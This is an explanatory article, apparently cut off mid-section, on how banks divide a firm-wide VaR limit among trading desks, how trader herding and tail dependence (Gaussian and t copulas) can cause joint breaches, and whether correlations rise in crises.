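# Crisis correlation and tail dependence in bank trading limits

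## How does a bank turn one loss limit into many desk limits?

A trading limit caps the risk that a bank's traders may take. Banks that trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives on their own account usually set one firm-wide limit and divide it among divisions, desks and sometimes individual traders. A desk is a group of traders with a common business, such as European shares or dollar interest rates. Because desks rarely all lose money on the same day, a bank can let the desk limits add up to more than the firm-wide limit. How much more depends on an estimate of how closely the desks' losses move together. Banks base that estimate largely on ordinary market days, but the firm-wide limit matters most on extreme days, when desks whose gains and losses used to offset each other may all lose money at once. Statisticians call the tendency of extreme losses to coincide "tail dependence".

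Banks usually set trading limits using value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a desk has a one-day VaR of $10m at the 99% level, the bank expects the desk to lose more than $10m on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not show how much more the desk could lose on those days. A related measure, expected shortfall, gives a partial indication by averaging the worst losses.

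*Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*, by Dresel, Härtl and Johanning, traces the spread of VaR limits to January 1996, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, amended its capital rules for market risk. Banks that wanted to use their own models under the new rules had to run bank-wide VaR limits. The paper, written in the early 2000s, describes how the big German banks handed these limits down from the top, typically once or twice a year. Some banks made the lower limits add up exactly to the total, which left a reserve in case losses hit everywhere at once. Others counted on diversification and let the lower limits add up to more than the total.

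A large bank sets loss limits at several levels. *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions* (Straßberger, 2006) describes a small hierarchy in which share portfolios roll up into an equity division, bond portfolios into a fixed-income division, and both divisions into one trading portfolio. Each portfolio and division has its own limit. The designer wants traders to be able to work independently, each watching only their own limit, and wants the overall limit to hold as long as every trader stays within theirs.

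### Adding up the desks

Suppose that trading losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. VaR is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.33 times at the 99% level), and the VaRs of several desks combine in the same way as standard deviations do:

VaR of the firm = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ × ρᵢⱼ )

The double sum runs over every pairing of a desk i with a desk j, including each desk paired with itself. The correlation between the two desks' results, ρᵢⱼ, measures how closely they follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two desks gain and lose in proportion, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 a loss at one desk comes with a proportionate gain at the other. A desk's correlation with itself is always 1.

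Suppose ten desks each have a VaR limit of $10m and use it fully. The ten pairings of a desk with itself contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000 to the sum under the root. The other ninety pairings contribute 100 × ρ each, or 9,000 × ρ in total. The firm's VaR is √1,000, or $31.6m, if the desks are uncorrelated, and √2,800, or $52.9m, at a correlation of 0.2. At a correlation of 1, it is the sum of the desks' VaRs, $100m. The diversification benefit is the amount by which the firm's VaR falls short of that sum. It is $68.4m at a correlation of 0, $47.1m at 0.2 and zero at 1.

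A bank that assumes a correlation of 0.2 between desks could set a firm-wide VaR limit of $53m and give each of its ten desks a $10m limit. If the correlation then rises to 0.4, the firm's VaR rises to $67.8m, 28% over the limit. If it rises to 1, the VaR is nearly double the limit. In both cases, the firm breaches its limit even though every desk has stayed within its own.

Adding more desks has a limited effect. With equal desks and a common correlation ρ above zero, the ratio of the firm's VaR to the sum of the desk limits approaches √ρ as the number of desks grows. If ρ is 0.2, the ratio is about 53% with ten desks and can't fall below about 45% however many are added.

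Banks estimate the correlations between assets from past prices. Glasserman (1999) describes in lecture notes how RiskMetrics, a system J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s, does this for hundreds of share prices, indices, interest rates and exchange rates, then combines the estimates with the holdings in a particular portfolio. Someone who sets limits months ahead doesn't yet know those holdings, and the correlation between traders' results depends on them. Dresel and colleagues give a simple case in which two traders each hold one stock. The correlation between their results equals the correlation between the stocks when both have bought, and has the opposite sign when one has sold short, betting on a fall. In another case, with three stocks between the two traders, the correlation between their results ranged from 0 to about 0.65 as they changed their holdings, while the correlations between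 the stocks stayed the same. Even a bank that knew the markets perfectly would therefore not know ρ in the formula until its traders had chosen their positions.

### Thirty traders and a mostly idle limit

To measure the effect of this uncertainty, Dresel and colleagues simulated a trading division of thirty traders over 20,000 days. Each trader deals in one stock, and the thirty stocks have the volatilities and correlations of the thirty members of the DAX, the main German share index. Every morning each trader decides, independently of the others, whether to buy or sell short, and guesses the direction correctly 55% of the time. Each trader uses the full personal limit and closes the position the next morning.

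The division as a whole is allowed a one-day VaR of €3m at the 99% level. The authors sized the thirty personal limits for the worst mix of positions they could think of under normal correlations. Because all the stocks are positively correlated, that mix is all thirty traders betting in the same direction. The resulting limits range from €108,391 for the trader with the least volatile stock to €315,735 for the one with the most volatile, and they sum to €5,043,514. When all thirty traders are long (holding stock in the hope of a rise), the formula combines these limits into a division VaR of exactly €3m.

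The thirty traders never all bet the same way in the 20,000 simulated days. If each picks a direction at random, that happens about once in 537 million days. On average the division used 31.38% of its €3m limit, and on the most lopsided day it used 80.91%. The formula gives a similar average. When traders pick their directions independently, about half of the pairs are on the same side and add to the risk, and about half are on opposite sides and reduce it, so the cross terms largely cancel. Setting those terms to zero and combining the thirty published limits gives a VaR of about €955,000, close to the simulated average of €941,404.

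Härtl and Johanning (2005), in *Risk Budgeting with Value at Risk Limits*, got almost the same figure, 31.45%, from a later version of the simulation. The simulation makes the simplifying assumptions that returns are normally distributed, correlations never change, and every trader uses their full limit. Real traders leave part of their limits unused, which would leave even more of the total limit idle.

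Perold (2005), in *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms*, argues that risk capital, the money a firm holds to absorb trading losses, has a cost of its own. An earlier version of the paper contained data on a New York investment bank with twenty trading businesses. Dresel and colleagues report from it that the bank needed only 29.8% of the capital that the businesses would have needed in total if each had stood alone. They attribute this to very small and sometimes negative correlations between interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities. If the businesses were of equal size, the formula would imply an average correlation of only about 0.04.

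Dresel and colleagues see a close match between this bank and their simulation, but the two similar percentages have different denominators. Perold's figure compares the diversified total with the sum of the stand-alone figures, while the 31.38% compares it with the firm-wide limit, which already allows for some diversification. Measured in Perold's way, the simulated division comes to about 19%. In both cases, the diversification benefit is so large that most of the capital behind the separate limits looks unnecessary on a normal day.

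### The pull towards looser limits

A manager will want to use the idle two thirds of an expensive limit. In the simulation, the division earned an average of €180,317 a day, a return of 6.02% on the €3m of allocated risk capital. The return rose to 18.18% in a comparison case where a central authority learns the direction of all thirty traders' positions each morning, then scales every position until the division's VaR is exactly €3m. The average trader could then run a VaR of about €560,000, so the thirty individual VaRs summed to about €16.8m while the division's VaR stayed at €3m.

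The paper concedes that no bank could run a trading floor through such a bottleneck, so it also tries a more practical arrangement. It adds a thirty-first player, the "treasurer", who in a real bank might be a committee of chief traders and risk managers. The treasurer has no forecasting skill and can only buy or sell an index of the thirty stocks. After the traders have taken their positions, the treasurer calculates the division's VaR and trades enough of the index to bring it to €3m. In one version, the traders keep their original limits and the treasurer takes up any VaR they leave unused. In the other, every trader's limit is multiplied by 2.5, and the treasurer offsets the excess whenever the traders' combined VaR goes over €3m.

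| Arrangement in the simulation by Dresel and colleagues | Average daily profit | Standard deviation of daily profit | Worst day in 20,000 | Return on allocated risk capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits only | €180,317 | €416,360 | −€2.13m | 6.02% |
| Original limits, treasurer fills the rest | €363,284 | €1,270,754 | −€5.65m | 12.11% |
| Limits times 2.5, treasurer offsets or fills | €485,100 | €1,278,079 | −€4.91m | 16.17% |
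| Central authority scales every position | €545,443 | €1,277,300 | −€5.53m | 18.18% |

The paper calls the version with the larger limits promising because it gives the most weight to the people who can forecast and, on the paper's measure of return, comes close to the central authority's result. But most of the extra profit is payment for extra risk. Compared with the original limits, average profit rose 2.7 times and its standard deviation 3.1 times, so the division earned slightly less for each euro of day-to-day variation.

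The treasurer's job also becomes much harder. With the larger limits, the thirty traders' combined VaR reached €6.07m on the worst day, before any offset. If the correlation between the index and the traders' combined book is ρ, the best possible offset using an index position leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the traders' VaR. Reducing €6.07m to €3m therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.87 in absolute value. In the simulation, the correlation was always high enough when an offset was needed, because a lopsided book of German shares looks much like the German index. The simulation uses a multiple of 2.5 because any larger multiple produced days on which the treasurer could not get back to €3m.

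All this assumes a treasurer who acts last, knows the correlations and can trade any amount at the going price. Burghof and Dresel (2002), in *Value at Risk with Informed Traders, Herding, and the Optimal Structure*, doubt that a bank can rely on this, because in turbulent markets it may not detect and hedge a concentration of risk quickly enough. If other firms hold the same positions and are selling them at the same time, the treasurer may also be unable to trade at the going price.

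If the treasurer is absent or late, the original limits allow the division a VaR of €3m, as designed, when all thirty traders are long and correlations are normal. If the correlations then go to one, the separate VaRs add up to €5.04m, which is 68% over the firm-wide limit. With the limits multiplied by 2.5, thirty long traders produce a VaR of €7.5m at normal correlations and €12.6m at a correlation of one. On paper the treasurer could still hedge the last case, because an index that moves exactly with the book is a perfect hedge, but getting back to €3m would require taking a short position with a VaR of €9.6m in the middle of a crash.

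Dresel and colleagues acknowledge that VaR describes a bank in normal operation, but that in a worst case the correlations between all assets converge to one. They conclude that a bank needs separate worst-case simulations and other protective capital in addition to its VaR limits.

Higher correlations between stocks do not by themselves hurt a bank whose traders are evenly split. If fifteen traders have bought and fifteen have sold short in equal amounts, and all stocks fall together, the gains and losses cancel. The large figures above also require one-sided positions, which are very rare in the simulation because it assumes that traders choose their positions without looking at each other's.

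### Traders who watch each other

Real traders sit in one room, so Burghof and Dresel asked what happens to a bank's VaR when traders can see what their colleagues are doing and draw sensible conclusions from it.

In the model, the market has a hidden trend, up or down with equal probability. Each share moves with the trend with probability q, so any two shares have a correlation of (2q − 1)². Each trader handles one share and receives a private signal about it that is right with probability p, somewhat better than a coin flip. The traders decide in turn, and each sees all earlier decisions. A trader gains one unit for getting the direction right and loses one for getting it wrong.

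If traders cannot see each other, one trader's mistake does not make another's more or less likely, so their mistakes diversify away however correlated the share prices are. For fifty isolated traders, the VaR is 0.238 units per trader at every level of share-price correlation. Burghof and Dresel point out that the correlation that matters to the bank is between its traders being right or wrong, which need not have much to do with the correlation between the things they trade.

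Now suppose each trader can see the earlier trades. Suppose also that a private signal is right 55% of the time, a value from the paper's examples, and that shares have a correlation of 0.2, so each share follows the market trend 72% of the time. The first trader has only the private signal and follows it. If the first trader buys, the second infers a 52% chance that the market trend is up, and therefore a 51% chance that any given share will rise. A private signal that is right 55% of the time is stronger evidence, so the second trader and the next few also follow their own signals.

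The inference grows stronger as buyers increasingly outnumber sellers. When purchases exceed sales by six, the probability of an upward trend in the model is 63%, and the probability that the next share will rise is 55.9%. Because this is just above 55%, the next trader will buy even if their private signal is to sell. This can happen to the seventh trader at the earliest.

Later traders can work out that this purchase revealed nothing about the trader's own signal. The next trader therefore faces the same evidence and buys too, as does everyone after that. Economists call this an informational cascade. The remaining private signals go unused, so the group learns nothing more about the trend once the cascade begins.

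Each trader in the cascade has acted rationally and is right slightly more often than before, 55.9% of the time instead of 55%. But the bank is worse off, because dozens of small independent risks have become one large bet on the trend. There is a 37% chance that the trend is actually downward, and if it is, each trader in the cascade has a 72% chance of being wrong. Cascades start sooner when correlations are higher. By the same arithmetic, a surplus of three purchases is enough at a correlation of 0.4, and two at 0.6.

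For fifty traders, the distribution of the bank's result becomes a blend of three curves: one for days without a cascade, one for cascades in the right direction, and one for cascades in the wrong direction. The two cascade curves give it much fatter tails than the distribution for fifty isolated traders. VaR per trader is the same 0.238 when the correlation between shares is very low, and rises with the correlation towards its value with no diversification. Above a correlation of 0.12, it exceeds the VaR of fifty traders who have no information and decide by coin flip. The DAX stocks in the thirty-trader simulation are well above that threshold, with an average correlation of about 0.33 when weighted by the size of the limits.

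Burghof and Dresel conclude that unrestricted communication is the worst way to organise a trading floor. Keeping the traders apart roughly doubles the return on risk capital. Schemes that hide early decisions until there are enough to be informative do somewhat better than isolation. At a correlation of 0.2, the best scheme they found raised the return per unit of VaR from 0.42 to 0.44, and at a correlation of 0.6 it raised the return to 0.57. Burghof and Dresel doubt that a bank's management could run such a scheme in practice.

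Whether herding endangers a bank depends on how the bank set its limits. Burghof and Dresel calculated the VaR for the case in which all fifty traders are long, for whatever reason, and it was always higher than the VaR with herding. A bank that sizes its desk limits for the all-long case, as in the original version of the thirty-trader simulation, is therefore covered against cascades, provided that the correlations between assets hold. A bank is in danger if it saw idle capacity, assumed that its traders act independently and raised their limits. In *Capital allocation with value-at-risk* (2005), Burghof and Sinha also conclude from the same kind of model that a bank that ignores herding sets its individual limits too loosely, because the returns in the resulting portfolios are positively correlated more often than it expects.

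The paper acknowledges that its simplified model is likely to exaggerate herding. The model's traders see every decision immediately, and delays or gaps in what they see would stop some cascades. Its bank is also too small to move prices. If a whole market were herding, prices would adjust and following the crowd would become less attractive. Dresel and colleagues add that clients prompt many of a bank's trades. A desk that buys a block of shares from a fund manager hasn't formed a view on the market, and perhaps only 5% of decisions are the kind of speculation that spreads from one trader to the next. None of these papers measures herding inside an actual bank, so the size of the effect remains a guess, but the mechanism needs only a correlation of 0.2, a weak signal and traders who can see what the next desk is doing.

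### Full use or strict limits

Straßberger sets four requirements for a system of limits. The firm-wide limit must always hold, the upper limits must hold whenever the lower ones do, each desk must be able to apply its limit without knowing what the others are doing, and the bank must allocate all of its risk capital. He then shows that always keeping within the firm-wide limit conflicts with allocating all of the capital, so management has to choose between them.

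A bank's desk limits depend on the correlation it assumes between the desks' losses. Suppose the firm-wide limit is $10m and two desks get equal limits. Each desk can have $5m if the bank assumes a correlation of 1, $5.8m if it assumes 0.5, $7.1m if it assumes 0, and the full $10m if it assumes −0.5. The bank has to choose a correlation in advance, and its choice will be either too high or too low. If it assumes 0 and both desks use their limits fully, their joint VaR will be $12.2m if the correlation turns out to be 0.5 and $14.1m if it turns out to be 1. If the correlation turns out to be −0.5, they will use only $7.1m of the $10m firm-wide limit.

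A bank could reset the limits every day. Burghof and Müller (2006), in *Allocation of Economic Capital in Banking*, model a bank that does this using current estimates of correlations and of each trader's skill, but they present it as a theoretical benchmark and call daily reallocation less than realistic. Straßberger considers a "super trader", much like the treasurer in the thirty-trader simulation, but objects that the super trader's own positions immediately change the correlations they are meant to correct. He also considers an internal market where desks could sell unused capacity to each other, but he expects managers to exploit information that headquarters lacks, and he sees no good way for such a market to price an unknown correlation.

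For a bank that wants certainty, Straßberger proposes assuming the highest possible correlation. The desk limits then add up to no more than the firm-wide limit, and much of the capital usually lies unused. A bank whose desk limits add up to more than that accepts an occasional breach of the firm-wide limit. Straßberger leaves that choice to management and its attitude to risk.

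## What is tail dependence, and why can a correlation figure miss it?

The correlation a bank uses to combine two desks' limits is averaged over all days, most of them uneventful. Two desks can have zero correlation and still breach their VaRs on the same day far more often than independent desks would.

Suppose markets are turbulent on one day in twenty, and two desks breach their 99% VaR only on turbulent days. On such a day, each desk has a 20% chance of a breach, whatever happens at the other. Each desk then breaches on 5% × 20% = 1% of all days, as a 99% VaR implies. Both breach on 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of all days, or once in 500 days, compared with once in 10,000 days if their breaches were independent across all days.

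A loss at one desk can make a large result at the other more likely even when the correlation between them is zero. The correlation is zero if each desk's average result is zero on both calm and turbulent days and the large result is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Correlation misses this relation because it measures only straight-line relations.

### Separating the size of losses from their timing

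To describe such coincidences, statisticians separate how large each desk's losses are from how the losses of different desks line up. They replace each daily result with its percentile among that desk's own results. A day among the desk's worst 1% becomes a number no higher than 0.01, whether the desk lost $2m or $200m. Every desk's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the only information left is which percentiles occur together. A copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles:

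P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

X₁ and X₂ are the two desks' results on the same day, with losses as negative numbers. F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first desk's result is x₁ or worse, F₂ is the equivalent for the second desk, and C is the copula. *Copulas* (Mikosch, 2005) explains that a modeller can also work in reverse, choosing a distribution for each desk, choosing the copula separately, and combining them into a valid joint distribution.

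The coefficient of lower tail dependence measures how often the worst percentiles coincide:

λ = lim P(X₂ ≤ F₂⁻¹(q) | X₁ ≤ F₁⁻¹(q)) = lim C(q, q) / q, as q falls to 0

Here q is a small probability, and F₁⁻¹(q) is the result that the first desk matches or falls below on a share q of days. If q is 0.01, this is a loss equal to the desk's 99% VaR. The vertical bar means "given that", so the expression is the probability that the second desk has one of its worst days given that the first desk has one. "Lim" is the value this probability approaches as "worst" comes to mean the worst 1% of days, then the worst 0.1%, and so on. The second form, which *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) uses, divides the probability that both desks have such a day by the probability that a given desk does. If λ is zero, the share of one desk's extreme losses that coincide with an extreme loss at the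 other shrinks towards zero as the losses considered become more extreme. If λ is 0.25, that share approaches a quarter.

### The Gaussian and t copulas

Two copulas, the Gaussian and the Student t, dominate the discussion in finance, and a modeller can simulate them in almost the same way. *Quantitative Risk Management*, a set of course slides by Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, explains how. For the Gaussian copula, the computer draws one normally distributed number per desk, with the chosen correlations, and converts each number to its percentile. For the t copula, it multiplies all of a day's numbers by the same random factor before converting them. A large factor makes that day's numbers large at every desk, much like the turbulent days in the example above. The factor varies widely when a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, is small. As ν grows, the factor varies less and the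 t copula approaches the Gaussian.

The Gaussian copula has a λ of zero at every correlation below 1. For the t copula,

λ = 2 · t_{ν+1}( −√( (ν+1)(1−ρ) / (1+ρ) ) )

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of the Student t distribution with ν+1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0, the number in the outer brackets is −√5, or −2.24. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom falls below that 3.8% of the time, so λ is about 0.08. At a correlation of 0.5 the number is −1.29, the probability is 12.7%, and λ is about 0.25.

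Banks set trading limits at finite thresholds, so dependence at those thresholds matters as well as its limiting value in the extreme tail. The table gives the chance that a second desk breaches its VaR when the first does, with ρ at 0.5 for both copulas.

| VaR level | Independent desks | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
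| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The two copulas give fairly similar figures at the 95% level, but at 99.9% the t copula's figure is about five times as high. A bank could therefore choose a copula that fits its moderately bad days well but is badly wrong about its worst ones.

*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* states that zero tail dependence is not equivalent to independence in the tail. Under the Gaussian copula, λ is zero, but the table shows that a breach of 99% VaR at one desk still makes a breach at the other thirteen times as likely as it would be if the desks were independent.

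A second coefficient, η, covers the cases between independence and tail dependence. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) describes a model by Ledford and Tawn in which the probability of a joint extreme shrinks roughly in proportion to q^(1/η), where q is each desk's probability of a breach. η is 1 for tail-dependent desks and ½ for independent desks. For the Gaussian copula it is (1+ρ)/2, or 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5. When the bank moves from 99% to 99.9% VaR, a joint breach becomes 100 times rarer if the desks are independent, about 24 times rarer under the Gaussian copula and about 11 times rarer under the t copula.

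Both coefficients compare the desks at equal percentiles, such as the worst 1% of each. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, point out that extremes may cluster at unequal percentiles, for instance where one desk is in its worst 0.1% and the other in its worst 5%, and that the usual measures can then understate the danger. They prove that this cannot happen with the Gaussian copula, whose dependence is strongest at equal percentiles, so its zero tail dependence is not a result of comparing the wrong percentiles.

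### How many days between joint breaches?

To turn these probabilities into waiting times, suppose that all desks have the same correlation ρ with one another. Each desk's number in the Gaussian copula is then the sum of a market-wide part M, shared by all the desks, and a part of its own. Once M is known, the desks are independent of each other, so the probability that all n desks breach is the single-desk probability raised to the power n. Averaging over M gives

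P(all n desks breach) = average over M of Φ( (√ρ · M − 2.326) / √(1−ρ) )ⁿ

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, M is a standard normal number that is high when markets do badly, and 2.326 is the 99% threshold. For the t copula with four degrees of freedom, the threshold becomes 3.747 multiplied by a second random number that the desks also share, and the average runs over that number too. One divided by the result is the average number of trading days between joint breaches.

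| Dependence between desks | Both of two desks breach 99% VaR once in | All of five desks breach 99% VaR once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10,000 days | 10 billion days |
| t copula, ν = 4, ρ = 0 | 1,060 days | 117,000 days |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | 770 days | 13,400 days |
| t copula, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 350 days | 1,740 days |

Each desk can have the same individual distribution in the first two rows, for example a normal one, and the correlation between the desks is zero in both. If each desk has a VaR of $10m, the square-root formula gives a firm-wide VaR of $14.1m in both rows, but joint breaches are more than nine times as frequent under the t copula. In the two rows at 0.5, ρ is a parameter of the copula, and the correlation between the desks' results may differ slightly from it, depending on their individual distributions.

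The difference between the two copulas grows as desks are added. At ρ = 0.5, a joint breach is 2.2 times as frequent under the t copula as under the Gaussian copula for two desks, and 7.7 times as frequent for five. Assuming 250 trading days a year, all five desks breach together about once in 53 years under the Gaussian copula and once in seven under the t copula. Going from two desks to five makes a joint breach 17 times rarer under the Gaussian copula, because each of the three added desks has a separate chance of avoiding a breach. Under the t copula it becomes only five times rarer, because a large shared factor makes a breach more likely at every desk on the same day.

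These waiting times are based on how often breaches occur and don't measure the size of the firm's loss. The t copula is also symmetric, so at a correlation of zero, a large loss at both desks is no more likely than a large loss at one and a large gain at the other. On some of the model's extreme days, one desk's gain therefore offsets the other's loss.

### Pitfalls of correlation

Correlation is a natural measure of dependence for normal distributions and for the wider elliptical family, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace several errors to people applying rules that hold for these distributions to losses that are not elliptically distributed.

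One such error is to think that the desks' individual distributions and their correlation together determine the joint distribution. The first two rows of the table above are a counterexample.

Another mistake is to assume that any correlation between −1 and 1 is possible. Suppose two desks' losses are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed, and the logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 4. If both losses depend on the same single market factor and always rise and fall together, the size of one determines the size of the other. Yet their correlation is only 0.014, because the relation between them is so far from linear. A risk manager who saw that figure would conclude that the desks diversify each other almost perfectly.

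A firm's VaR can be higher when its desks' losses are less correlated, contrary to what people often assume. For example, two desks might each earn a little on most days and lose $10m with a probability of 0.9%. Neither desk has a loss at the 99% level, because the probability of its loss is below 1%. If the two desks always lose together, the firm has no loss at that level either. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses is 1.8%, and the firm's 99% VaR is nearly $10m. Straßberger's cautious rule of assuming the highest possible correlation therefore guarantees the firm-wide limit only if losses are roughly elliptical. The guarantee can fail for desks that sell insurance against rare events, as some options desks do.

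### Too few bad days to count

The coefficient of tail dependence is hard to measure because joint extremes are rare, so a bank can't easily tell which copula is right. In 1,000 trading days, about four years, two desks with ρ at 0.5 would both breach their 99% VaR on the same day 1.3 times on average under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 times under the t copula. The counts overlap heavily, however. If days are independent, the Gaussian copula still produces three or more joint breaches in about 14% of such four-year records, and the t copula produces one or none in about 22%. With five desks, the t copula produces no joint breach in more than half of the records, so a bank that saw none would have learned very little. Real markets have turbulent stretches in which breaches cluster, so four years of data hold even less information than this calculation assumes.

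A lower threshold gives more data, but about less extreme days, where the two copulas are hard to tell apart. Analysts usually make an assumption about how the tail behaves, and that assumption can determine the answer. *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) examines what happens when an analyst assumes tail dependence but the data come from a Gaussian copula. The desks' losses are still related at any threshold with enough data to use, so the fitted model reports tail dependence that vanishes further out. An analyst who took the Gaussian figure at 99% VaR in the earlier table as the limit would put λ at 0.13 when it is zero. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* notes that most applied work assumed tail dependence because the joint probability was hard to estimate otherwise. A bank that adopts the Gaussian copula can just as easily make the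 opposite error, because that choice sets λ to zero regardless of the data.

The problem gets worse with more desks. Mikosch gives the example of a portfolio of 200 assets with two years of daily returns, or about 500 observations. Even a normal distribution for that portfolio has 19,900 separate correlations to estimate. Measuring λ for every pair would still not be enough, because infinitely many joint distributions share the same pairwise coefficients but can differ in how often three or more desks fail together.

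A bank therefore chooses its copula largely by judgement. Past data can rule out some choices, such as independence between desks whose results visibly move together, but four years of results can't reliably distinguish a joint disaster every 53 years from one every seven.

### The case for simpler models

Mikosch thinks the copula is the wrong tool altogether and compares its popularity to the emperor's new clothes. He argues that people choose particular copulas because the mathematics is convenient, and that fitting a copula separately from the individual distributions adds uncertainty because both must be estimated from the same sample. He also finds little theory on whether a well-fitting copula leads to a well-fitting joint distribution. He would rather use any ordinary joint distribution that suits the problem and that statisticians know how to fit.

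The multivariate t distribution is an obvious candidate for setting desk limits. It adds one parameter to the normal distribution, the degrees of freedom ν, and has the tail dependence of the t copula. It is elliptical, so VaR is still a fixed multiple of the standard deviation and the square-root formula for combining desks remains exact. With four degrees of freedom, the multiple is 2.65 at the 99% level and 5.07 at the 99.9% level, compared with 2.33 and 3.09 for the normal distribution.

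Under this model, a bank that measured each desk's VaR and the correlations correctly would get the correct firm-wide VaR and diversification benefit, even with tail dependence. But if it used the normal distribution, it would underestimate how bad a breach could be, because the 99.9% loss is 1.9 times the 99% loss under the t distribution and only 1.3 times under the normal. It would also expect simultaneous breaches to be much rarer than they are.

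Mikosch objects that the shared random factor affects every part of an elliptical portfolio equally, and that extreme results can occur in every direction. But a bank might have good reason to think that its credit desks share a factor that barely affects its currency desks, or that its desks lose together more often than they gain together. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil (2005) construct a variant for each situation. A grouped t copula lets the strength of dependence in the extremes differ between groups of desks, and a skewed t copula can treat joint losses and joint gains differently. Each variant needs more parameters, which the bank has to estimate from the same few bad days.

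Mikosch's last objection, that copulas are "essentially static models", also applies to the plain multivariate t distribution. A bank that fits either one to several years of data assumes that the dependence between its desks stayed the same throughout. If correlations rise in a crisis, even a well-chosen t copula whose correlation was estimated over both calm and turbulent years will understate how often the desks fail together during the crisis.

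## Do correlations really rise in a crisis?

Traders often say that all correlations go to one in a crisis. In *Evaluating "correlation breakdowns" during periods of market volatility*, Loretan and English quote a former global risk manager of a large financial firm who said more carefully in 1997 that "during major market events, correlations change dramatically".

Measured correlations usually rise in a crisis, though seldom close to one. The average correlation between yield spreads on a selection of bonds rose from 0.11 in the first half of 1998 to 0.37 after Russia's financial crisis that August. The average correlation of weekly returns across twelve large stock markets rose from 0.23 before the crash of October 1987 to 0.39 after it. Hong Kong's stock market began to crash on 17 October 1997. Over the following month, its average correlation with 27 other markets was 0.53, compared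 with 0.20 over the previous 21 months. Its highest correlation that month was 0.90, with Germany. A few correlations fell, including those with India and the United States.

Correlations averaged over whole recessions differ much less from those in other periods. AnalystPrep's *Empirical Properties of Correlation*, a set of exam notes, reports that the average correlation between stocks in the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 2012 was 37.0% in recessions, 32.7% in normal periods and 27.5% in expansions. Recessions last for many months and include many quiet days, so these averages don't show how correlations behaved in the worst weeks.

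Even a moderate rise in correlations can force a bank to cut its positions. Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that interest rates in different countries moved together unusually closely in 1994. This reduced the benefit of spreading positions across countries, and the bank withdrew from substantial positions.

### A higher correlation from an unchanged relation

A statistical objection applies to all of these comparisons. The correlation between two markets rises when one becomes more volatile, even if the link between them stays the same.

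Suppose two share indices, x and y, each normally have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Movements in x then account for 0.25 of y's variance, which is the square of the correlation, and independent news about y accounts for the other 0.75. Now let x's variance rise fivefold while y responds to each movement in x just as before. The part of y's variance that x accounts for grows from 0.25 to 1.25, and the independent part stays at 0.75. The first part is now 62.5% of the total, so the correlation rises to the square root of 0.625, or about 0.79.

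Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility*, give the general formula for two normally distributed returns:

ρ_A = ρ / √( ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) / Var(x|A) )

Here ρ is the correlation over all days and ρ_A is the correlation over a subset of days, A, chosen by the value of x. Var(x) is the variance of x over all days, and Var(x|A) is its variance over the days in A. For the example above, the formula gives 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/5), which is again 0.79.

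| Correlation at normal variance | Variance of x doubles | Variance of x rises fivefold | Variance of x rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| −0.3 | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Increases of this size do occur. The economist Rigobon writes in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016) that variances commonly rise tenfold when a crisis spreads between countries. Under the formula, variance would have to rise about thirteenfold for that alone to raise the correlation between bond spreads from 0.11 to 0.37, as happened in 1998.

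The same thing happens when nothing has changed and an analyst merely sorts the days afterwards. Loretan and English drew 1,000 pairs of random numbers from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation was 0.81 among the pairs in which x was extreme (roughly the outer 5%) and 0.45 among the rest. They then simulated 2.5 million "quarters" of sixty days each, with the same true correlation. The median correlation was 0.36 in quarters when x happened to have less than half its normal variance, and 0.61 in the most volatile quarters.

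To see whether this could explain real data, they took daily returns on the British FTSE and German DAX share indices from 1991 to mid-1999. They repeatedly drew sixty days at random from the whole period to estimate the correlation expected at each level of volatility if the relation never changed. Only a few of the 34 actual quarters fell outside the resulting 90% band, about as many as chance would produce. The high correlation in the turbulent second half of 1998, when volatility was also high, therefore needs no special explanation.

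However, the test is weak. In the simulation with a constant correlation of 0.5, the 90% band for a quarter of ordinary volatility runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so the test could easily miss a real change in the relationship. Loretan and English also did not distinguish between rising and falling markets.

### What remained of contagion

Economists who study crises want to know whether trouble spreads through links that always exist or through new ones that appear under stress. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, call the first interdependence and the second contagion, and they define contagion as a significant rise in the correlation between markets after a shock. Earlier studies had found plenty of it, but had compared raw correlations. Forbes and Rigobon turned the formula round to remove the effect of volatility:

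ρ = ρᵤ / √( 1 + δ × (1 − ρᵤ²) )

In this version, ρᵤ is the raw correlation during the crisis and δ is the proportional increase in variance, which is 4 if variance is five times its earlier level. With δ at 4, a raw correlation of 0.79 adjusts back to 0.5.

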